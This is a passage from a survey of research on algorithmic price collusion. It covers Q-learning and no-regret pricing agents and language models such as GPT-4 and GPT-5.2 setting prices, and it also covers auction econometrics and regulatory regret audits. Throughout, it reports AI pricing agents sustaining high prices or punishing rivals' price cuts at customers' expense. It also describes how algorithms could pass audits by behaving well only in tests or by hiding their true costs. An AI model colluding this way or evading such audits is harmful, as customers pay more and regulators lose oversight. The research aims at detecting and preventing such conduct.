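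The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. They report that the finding also holds with unequal costs or demand and with different numbers of sellers.

In a later replication, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), two such agents charged about 1.82 and had a profit index of 0.88. Another, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), found that when one agent undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, which made undercutting unprofitable.

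Many economists treat punishment as a defining feature of collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude if they reward each other for keeping prices high and punish departures from those prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners' strategies amount to the harshest punishment, a permanent return to the competitive price after any price cut.

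It is less clear how much this should worry regulators. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm's objective. Q-learners in these experiments play millions of periods, and a shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than a century to complete one million.

### High prices from statistical error

Q-learners can also keep prices high when they can't remember past prices and so can't punish a rival for cutting its price. Hartline attributes this to the learners mistakenly treating each price's payoffs as random draws from a fixed distribution, when the payoffs depend on a rival that is also learning.

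Suppose each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. The low price earns more whichever price the rival charges: 36.8 instead of 33.7 if the rival charges the high price, and 22.3 instead of 11.8 if it charges the low one. But if both agents last charged the low price at the same time and have since moved to the high one, each estimates that the low price earns about 22 and the high price about 34, so both stay at the high price. An agent that also calculated what the low price would have earned in the current period would arrive at 36.8 and switch.

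Hartline describes an experiment by Asker and colleagues that fits this account. Memoryless Q-learners reached competitive prices when they learned what every price would have earned, and higher prices when they saw only the profit from the price they had charged. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, spontaneous coupling, in which the errors of agents that learn together become correlated.

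Tran and Yu found such an error in a simulated trading market, where informed traders can act as a cartel by placing smaller orders. Their Q-learners went 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel outcome, although neither trader ever reacted to the other. A version that valued only immediate profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. Both versions had stopped placing large orders after those orders did badly by chance, and the problem disappeared when they also learned from the orders they had not placed.

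These agents were all built to maximize reward, but the high prices in this second group came from bad estimates. A seller that correctly maximized its reward against the same rival would have charged less than the rival. The remedy is to count what every alternative price would have earned, which a no-regret learner with full information also does.

### Markets where every seller minimizes regret

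If all sellers have vanishing swap regret, their average play approaches the correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. This forces prices down sharply in a winner-takes-all market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager et al., 2026) cites a proof that in every correlated equilibrium of this game, each firm earns at most the margin of a single price step. With prices in whole cents, that is one cent per customer.

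Low external regret alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices, for the same reason that the bidders in the earlier first-price auction could keep their bids low without regret. However, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that two sellers who both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, reach competitive prices in the winner-takes-all market.

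Bichler and colleagues let seven standard algorithms play each other in every combination for ten million periods. Prices became competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include the bandit algorithm UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. UCB has vanishing regret only if each option's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when the rival is learning too.

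PPO, one of the other six algorithms, maximizes cumulative reward, yet it ended near the competitive price in five of its seven pairings. A long-run reward objective therefore doesn't produce high prices by itself. The regret guarantees also took a long time to benefit customers. Pairs reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods when both algorithms were given what every price would have earned, but typically took about 600,000 when they were given only their own profits.

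### One regret minimizer against one optimizer

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues then change only one of the two sellers. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the optimizer, chooses whatever pricing strategy earns it the most against that algorithm. Both sellers have zero costs, and the cheaper one gets every customer. The monopoly price is 1, which is also the price ceiling, and the competitive price is close to zero.

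The optimizer can't profit by simply charging 1, because the learner will settle just below it and take every sale. It does better by drawing its price at random each round:

| Optimizer's price | Learner's price | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | just below 1 | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| evenly random from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
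| random, weighted towards 1 | just below 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

In the second row, a learner charging $p$ sells whenever the optimizer's price is higher, which happens with probability $1-p$. The learner's average profit is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The optimizer then draws a price below 0.5 in half of the rounds and sells in those rounds at an average price of 0.25.

For the third row, the optimizer chooses its prices so that

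$$\Pr(\text{optimizer's price} \ge p) = \frac{1}{e\,p} \quad\text{for } p \text{ between } 1/e \text{ and } 1.$$

The optimizer therefore charges exactly 1 about 37% of the time. A learner that charges any $p$ in this range earns $p \times 1/(ep) = 1/e$, or about 0.37, so it has no reason to prefer a low price. By charging 1 slightly more often, the optimizer can make the learner settle on a price just below 1. The optimizer then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37.

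The average price of 0.74 matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for the optimizer's best fixed strategy on grids of up to 200 prices. Their proven result is much weaker, guaranteeing the optimizer only about 0.01 per round when it prices evenly at random. But the theorem holds for every no-regret algorithm and every optimizer that earns at least as much as it would by pricing evenly at random.

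Neither seller threatens the other, since the optimizer never reacts to the learner. The result also holds if the learner has low swap regret. The manipulation theorems still apply, so low swap regret limits the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, but in this game that value is far above the competitive profit. The extra profit comes at the expense of customers, not the learner, which earns as much as the optimizer.

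The optimizer could not have done this while minimizing its own regret. If the learner's prices were held fixed at just below 1, the optimizer would have earned nearly 1 per round by always charging slightly less. Its external regret is therefore about 0.63 per round. It does not switch to that lower price because the learner would lower its own price in response.

### A regret minimizer inside a cartel

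Larger markets are less vulnerable to this. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts from $N$ AI agents in equilibrium in a repeated winner-takes-all market, possibly at the monopoly price of 1. One seller then replaces its agent with a no-regret strategy, the paper's model of a person setting prices by hand.

Suppose the sellers were sharing the monopoly revenue equally, so that each earned $1/N$. Because they were in equilibrium, the seller that switched can't earn more than about $1/N$ afterwards. It also has no regret, so no fixed price $p$ would have earned it more than that. Its rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed $p$ in at most a fraction $1/(Np)$ of the rounds. Adding this up over all values of $p$ gives

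$$\text{average price} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{Np}\right)dp \;=\; \frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

Collina and colleagues prove a bound of 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred, for any seller whose profit was at or below the median. If several sellers switch, prices fall further whatever strategies the others use. The bound is then 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The weak point is the assumption that the remaining agents keep their old strategies. If they can recognize which seller has switched and adapt, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

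### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer began the work on language models with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), which Garra describes in detail. They had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's duopoly for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes, but not the demand formula.

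The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both set the user's long-run profit as the model's top priority. The first added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability." The second encouraged risky experiments and stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Garra found the same difference with DeepSeek-V3.1, which charged 1.73 on average with the first prompt and 1.40 with the second. Both prompts stated the same objective, so the rest of the wording must have caused the difference.

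Studies from autumn 2026 cover many more models:

| Study | Model | Sellers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | above 1 with both prompts |
| | GPT-5 | 2 | 0.54 and 0.36 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | −3.1 with the more competitive prompt |
| Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 0.72 |
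| | DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 0.24 |
| | GPT-5 nano | 4 | no gain over competition |

The index measures median prices in *Faithful yet Collusive* and profits in Lee's study. GPT-5 nano gained nothing because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

Lee gave all four models the same instruction to maximize long-run profit, the same 20-period history and as little reasoning as each provider allowed, so the differences come from the models themselves. In markets with mixed models, Gemini tended to raise the price, but the Claude and DeepSeek sellers priced slightly below Gemini and made more money. A regulator who targeted the seller that raised the price would miss the sellers that profited most.

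### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues varied how a seller uses a model. In one arrangement, the model set a price every period after receiving the full price history, including its rival's prices. In another, it updated its strategy every 25 or 50 periods, received a summary of its own results without its rival's prices, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices. When two copies of the same agent competed in a winner-takes-all market, customers kept 15% of the possible gains from trade in the first arrangement and 95% in the second.

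The team then changed the features one at a time in the market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the price index, and all the changes together reduced it to 0.13. An agent needs detailed information about its rival to sustain high prices with a copy of itself, but hiding that information doesn't always help customers. In one mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and followed its rival's price increases.

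The same paper compares language models directly with no-regret algorithms. Over 2,000 periods, the agent that read summaries earned an average of 71% to 72% of all profits against each of four algorithms: UCB, PPO and two bandit algorithms that minimize regret, Exp3 (external regret) and BM-RM (swap regret). It did this mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning, which benefited customers. The agent that read full histories did worse against a no-regret algorithm that learned what every price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the model and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods, until the model gave up its high price. The model had held a high price that its rival could easily undercut, which is the mistake in the first row of the earlier table, and it didn't find the random pricing that would have made high prices profitable.

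### Do language models punish price cuts?

High prices don't show that language models enforce a cartel. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's prices tended to follow its rival's previous price, as they would if it punished cuts. They also inserted worries about price wars into the model's notes, after which it charged more. But Tran and Yu found the same correlation between prices with a model told to care only about current profit. When a rival cuts its price in this market, a seller that maximizes current profit also lowers its own, by 29% to 44% of the cut.

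Tran and Yu therefore copied running markets, forced a price cut in one copy, and compared the rival's behavior in the two copies. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched them in full, while a version prompted to pursue only current profit did not. Still, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B also lowered its price after a cut by more than a seller maximizing current profit would, but it did the same when prompted to pursue only current profit, so the response wasn't evidence of punishment. Several other models wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

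### Training a language model on profit

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning on profit, which separates the objective from the prompt more cleanly. They varied the rival in training and whether the model's reward included later profits or only those of the current period. One rival played Tit-for-Tat. Another, the cheater, undercut the monopoly price in about half the periods unless a costly price war deterred it. After training, each model played a copy of itself. The table gives results for one training run of each kind with Qwen3-0.6B:

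| Rival in training | Profits that count | Price index | Share of a 10% price cut that the copy matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| own copy | current and later | 0.06 | none |
| own copy | current only | 0.00 | 3% |
| Tit-for-Tat | current and later | 1.17 | none |
| cheater | current and later | 1.16 | all |
| cheater | current only | 0.05 | 3% |

Against Tit-for-Tat, models rewarded only for current profit also undercut their rival until prices were competitive. The objective mattered here, because high prices appeared only when the reward included later profits. But rewarding later profits wasn't enough by itself to raise prices, since models trained against their own copies stayed near the competitive price with either objective.

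Of the two models with high prices, the one trained against Tit-for-Tat had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so any competitor that undercut it would profit. The one trained against the cheater matched every cut, but matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. None of the models learned to wage the price war that would have deterred the cheater, because they almost never tried it.

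No experiment described here trained the same language model once on profit and once on regret in the same market. The closest evidence comes from the model rewarded only for current profit. Like a minimizer of external regret, it ignores how its rival will react later.

### Bringing prices down

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the prompt that had led to high prices. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced the price index from 0.57 to 0.24. When Garra subtracted expected damages for overcharging from the profits the agents saw, the index fell to 0.08, although nobody told the agents about the penalty. Adding a third seller with random prices centred on the old competitive price pushed the other sellers' prices below the competitive level for the new market. Changing the reward or the market worked better than changing the prompt, but each result comes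 from only seven runs.

Sivachandran and Paleja instead change how Q-learners learn. They subtract a penalty from an agent's reward according to how differently it behaves after its rival has undercut and after its rival has kept its price up:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{profit} - \lambda \times \text{distance between the two patterns of pricing}.$$

The distance is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if the two patterns never overlap. The penalty discourages retaliation, but two agents could still settle at the monopoly price and never react to each other. The researchers therefore also add artificial experiences to each agent's learning, in which it undercuts its rival and nobody retaliates. These teach the agent to judge a price cut as if its rival's price were fixed, which is the comparison used in external regret.

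With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty and the artificial experiences together reduced the profit index from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced it only partly, and the artificial experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, $\lambda$ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero.

The proof that the penalty removes punishment applies only to markets with two sellers, and the method targets only high prices that depend on punishment. An optimizer that charges random prices against a no-regret learner never reacts to its rival, so it would incur no penalty.

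## Evidence from real auctions and tests for regret in market data

Researchers know each agent's costs and objective in a simulated market, but an outsider watching a real market usually sees only bids or prices. For example, advertisers bid for slots next to search results, often through software. The search engine sees the bids but doesn't know what a click is worth to the advertiser, and the advertiser's regret can't be calculated without that value.

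Economists have usually inferred bidders' values by assuming that bidders are in equilibrium. If each bid is a best response to the others, an analyst can work backwards from the bid to the bidder's value. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that bidders have low external regret, and infers each bidder's value and regret together.

### Inferring value and regret from bids

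Let $v$ be the value of a click to the advertiser and $\epsilon$ its regret. For each fixed alternative bid $b'$, the analyst replays the past auctions with everyone else's bids unchanged. This gives the change in the advertiser's average clicks, $\Delta P(b')$, and in its average cost, $\Delta C(b')$. If the advertiser's regret is at most $\epsilon$, then for every $b'$

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \;\le\; \Delta C(b') + \epsilon.$$

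The two changes are known numbers, so each alternative bid puts one linear constraint on $v$ and $\epsilon$. Suppose an advertiser varied its bid over a week, and the analyst considers two alternatives:

| Bidding | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour in dollars | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the advertiser did | 10 | 10 | |
| Always low | 8 | 4 | $v \ge 3 - \epsilon/2$ |
| Always high | 12 | 14 | $v \le 2 + \epsilon/2$ |

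Bidding low would have lost 2 clicks and saved 6 dollars, so an advertiser that doesn't regret passing this up must value a click at 3 dollars or more. Bidding high would have bought 2 more clicks for 4 dollars, so not regretting that option requires a value of 2 dollars or less. No value satisfies both conditions, so the advertiser must have some regret. The smallest regret that fits the data is 1 dollar per hour, with a value of 2.50 dollars per click. At that value the advertiser earned 15 dollars per hour, and either alternative would have earned 16. If its regret can be as high as 2 dollars per hour, any value from 2 to 3 dollars fits.

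The data are therefore consistent with several pairs, and Nekipelov and colleagues take the one with the smallest regret as their estimate, though the true regret may be higher. Dropping the equilibrium assumption loses little precision. With $N$ auctions, their error shrinks like $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/3}$ for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium.

They applied the method to a week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were more likely to use algorithms. For each advertisement, they estimated regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the example above, this share is 1/16. In each account, almost 30% of the advertisements had regret that was negative or close to zero. The rest were spread roughly evenly between 0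 and 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value.

Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidding on the other 70% was still in a learning phase. That is possible, but one week of data can't confirm it. The method also assumes that a click's value stays constant all week, so a change in value could look like regret.

### Checking the method against known values

Microsoft's data don't contain the advertisers' true values, so they can't show whether the estimates are right. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran auctions in a laboratory, where they could set the values themselves. Their 120 subjects, in groups of five, bid for five advertising slots once a second for 25 minutes. Each subject had a randomly assigned value of 21 to 45 coins per click.

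The subjects never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the session went on. In the second half, they earned about 10% to 20% less on average than the best fixed bids would have earned. Subjects with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Low-value bidders do best by accepting the poorer slots, but these subjects kept overbidding to win better ones. Since the values were assigned at random, differences in ability or education can't explain the gap.

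The regret method estimated values about as well as methods that assume equilibrium. In auctions where bidding one's true value is always best, its typical error was 23%, the same as averaging each person's bids. In auctions like the ones search engines run, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

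In the second kind of auction, the method overestimated the lowest values by 37% on average. Someone who overbids looks like someone who values clicks more, so choosing the value that minimizes regret hides part of the mistake. An analyst who doesn't know the true values will therefore tend to underestimate regret.

### Predicting the next bid

Researchers can also test the assumption by checking whether it predicts what bidders do next. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on 13 popular keywords and several thousand bidders. They first estimated each bidder's value from its regret, then modelled the bidder as a no-regret learner that raises its bid when a slightly higher one would have earned more in the last hour, and lowers it when a slightly lower one would have.

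They compared this model with machine-learning methods that extrapolate from past bids, and with a bidder that plays the best response to the last hour. In a harder test, they fitted the models to nighttime bids and predicted daytime bids, using days when the two clearly differed. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers. The two tests use forecasts of different lengths, so errors are comparable only within a column.

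| Model | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Random forest | 10.4 | 20.3 |
| Prophet, a forecasting program | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4 | 19.7 |

The no-regret model was slightly worse than the best machine-learning methods when conditions stayed the same, and better when they changed. In the night-to-day test, its lead over the best machine-learning method was not statistically significant when the models predicted only one hour ahead.

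Noti and Syrgkanis reduced the model's average error under similar conditions from 12.0% to 10.8% by assuming that bidders also aim for a certain visibility on the page. Some advertisers may therefore want something besides profit from clicks. This complicates measuring regret, because an agent with high regret by the analyst's measure can have low regret by its own.

Kolumbus and Nisan cite both Bing studies as evidence that bids in advertising auctions are largely consistent with no-regret learning. But their own work implies that the values inferred from these bids may not be the users' true values. If users gain by misreporting their values to their bidding agents, the analyst recovers the values the agents were given.

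### Auditing a seller's prices

Competition regulators have a similar problem because they don't know a seller's cost, just as a bidder's value is unknown in auction data. Under current American law, collusion generally requires an explicit agreement, and pricing algorithms can keep prices high without one. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose requiring every pricing algorithm to show low swap regret in its own sales record.

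The regulator would not need to see the code, which may reveal little if the algorithm is a neural network. Testing algorithms in simulations is unreliable, since an algorithm could behave well only in the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A seller can meet the swap-regret requirement whatever its rivals do. The requirement uses swap regret because sellers with low external regret can still sustain high prices.

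The record lists each round's price, the resulting sales and the probability the algorithm gave to each available price. To estimate how much would have sold at other prices, the regulator divides observed sales by the probability of the price that was chosen, as a bandit learner does with its payoffs. If 0.4 units sell at a price that had a probability of 0.01, the estimate for that round is 40 units, so the estimates are very noisy. The regulator then calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result.

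### How much data an audit needs

Hartline summarizes the theorem on data requirements as follows. Let $k$ be the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\underline{\alpha}$ the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price, $\bar r$ the target regret and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. With probability $1-\delta$, the test passes a seller whose regret is at most $\bar r$ and fails one whose regret exceeds $2\bar r$, if the number of rounds is of order

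$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\underline{\alpha}\,\bar r}\right)^2 \log\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

With 10 prices, a maximum price of 1, an exploration probability of 0.01, a target regret of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is

$$\left(\frac{10}{0.01 \times 0.05}\right)^2 \ln 200 \;\approx\; 2.1 \text{ billion rounds}.$$

Including the constants in the 2024 paper raises the figure to about 6.8 billion. A seller posting a new price every second would need more than 200 years to post that many.

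Exploration also costs the seller money. An algorithm that doesn't explore enough can post a random price in 10% of rounds, which gives each of the ten prices a probability of at least 0.01. But this could increase its regret by as much as 0.1, twice the target. Halving the exploration halves that bound but raises the number of rounds needed to about 27 billion.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that sellers post every price with some minimum probability in every round. The minimum then applies only to prices the seller uses. For an unused price, the regulator assumes the highest sales consistent with the record. Since a higher price never sells more, these are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller used.

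Suppose a seller with no costs sells 0.4 units at a price of 0.5, earning 0.2. If it never posts a price of 0.6, the regulator assumes it would have sold 0.4 units at that price too, earning 0.24. If it never posts a price below 0.5, the regulator assumes it would have sold a full unit at 0.4, earning 0.4. The seller can skip some prices and still pass, but it will struggle to pass if it never tries low ones.

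The refinement also lets sellers choose their own set of prices. If an algorithm changes its pricing slowly enough, the regulator can estimate its probabilities from the prices alone, but nobody yet has a test for whether the change is slow enough. According to the paper, the method still needs a lot of data and is probably suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

### Sellers with unknown costs

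An uncompetitive seller can pass the audit if the regulator doesn't know its costs. Suppose that, at its rivals' current prices, a seller charging $p$ sells $1-p$ units. If each unit costs $c$, its most profitable price is $(1+c)/2$, which is 0.55 for a cost of 0.1 and 0.65 for a cost of 0.3. A seller with a cost of 0.1 that charges 0.65 has a regret of 0.01 per round, but it has the same sales record as a competitive seller with a cost of 0.3.

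Hartline and colleagues found this in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost would fail the seller, but one who considered 0.3 plausible would pass it, even though the algorithm had used the true cost throughout.

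These regrets are also far below the target of 0.05 in the calculation above. Lowering that target to 0.006 would raise the number of rounds needed for the guarantee to about 470 billion. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the simulation's estimates showed a similar pattern to the true regret with only a million rounds.

Regulators could investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, or require pricing software to log the cost its user enters. A log would not help if the user enters a false cost.

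Auditing sellers one at a time may miss coordination among them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders whose individual bids look competitive but move together. Using real auction data, it estimates that a coalition of five could take 4.6% to 10.6% of the seller's revenue, depending on how the analyst treats the data. This coordination doesn't raise a member's measured swap regret if the variation in its bids is random noise around the best response, a condition that the data make plausible but don't prove.

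### Low regret and the agent's objective

As with language models, low regret doesn't prove that an agent was built to minimize it. In a stable market, a successful profit maximizer finds the best price and keeps charging it, so its regret per round also approaches zero.

High regret is more informative about conduct, though it doesn't identify the objective either. The seller that drew random prices to keep a no-regret rival's prices high would fail the audit, while its rival would pass. But a badly designed algorithm meant to compete would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good algorithms are readily available.

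An observer can tell the two objectives apart only when they lead to different behaviour, such as in a market where rivals react to the agent's prices. The Bing studies provide little such evidence. Noti and Syrgkanis compared no-regret learners with short-sighted bidders and statistical forecasts, but not with a bidder that plans around its rivals' reactions.

A good record also covers only what happened. Suppose a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues would pass this seller even if the regulator knew about the coin flip, and they show that observable data alone can't support a judgment about the algorithm. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) instead looks for signs of collusion in how a strategy responds to prices, without needing to know demand or how the algorithm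 was trained. This could reveal a threat to punish price cuts even if no rival has triggered it yet, but the regulator would need access to the strategy as well as the sales record.
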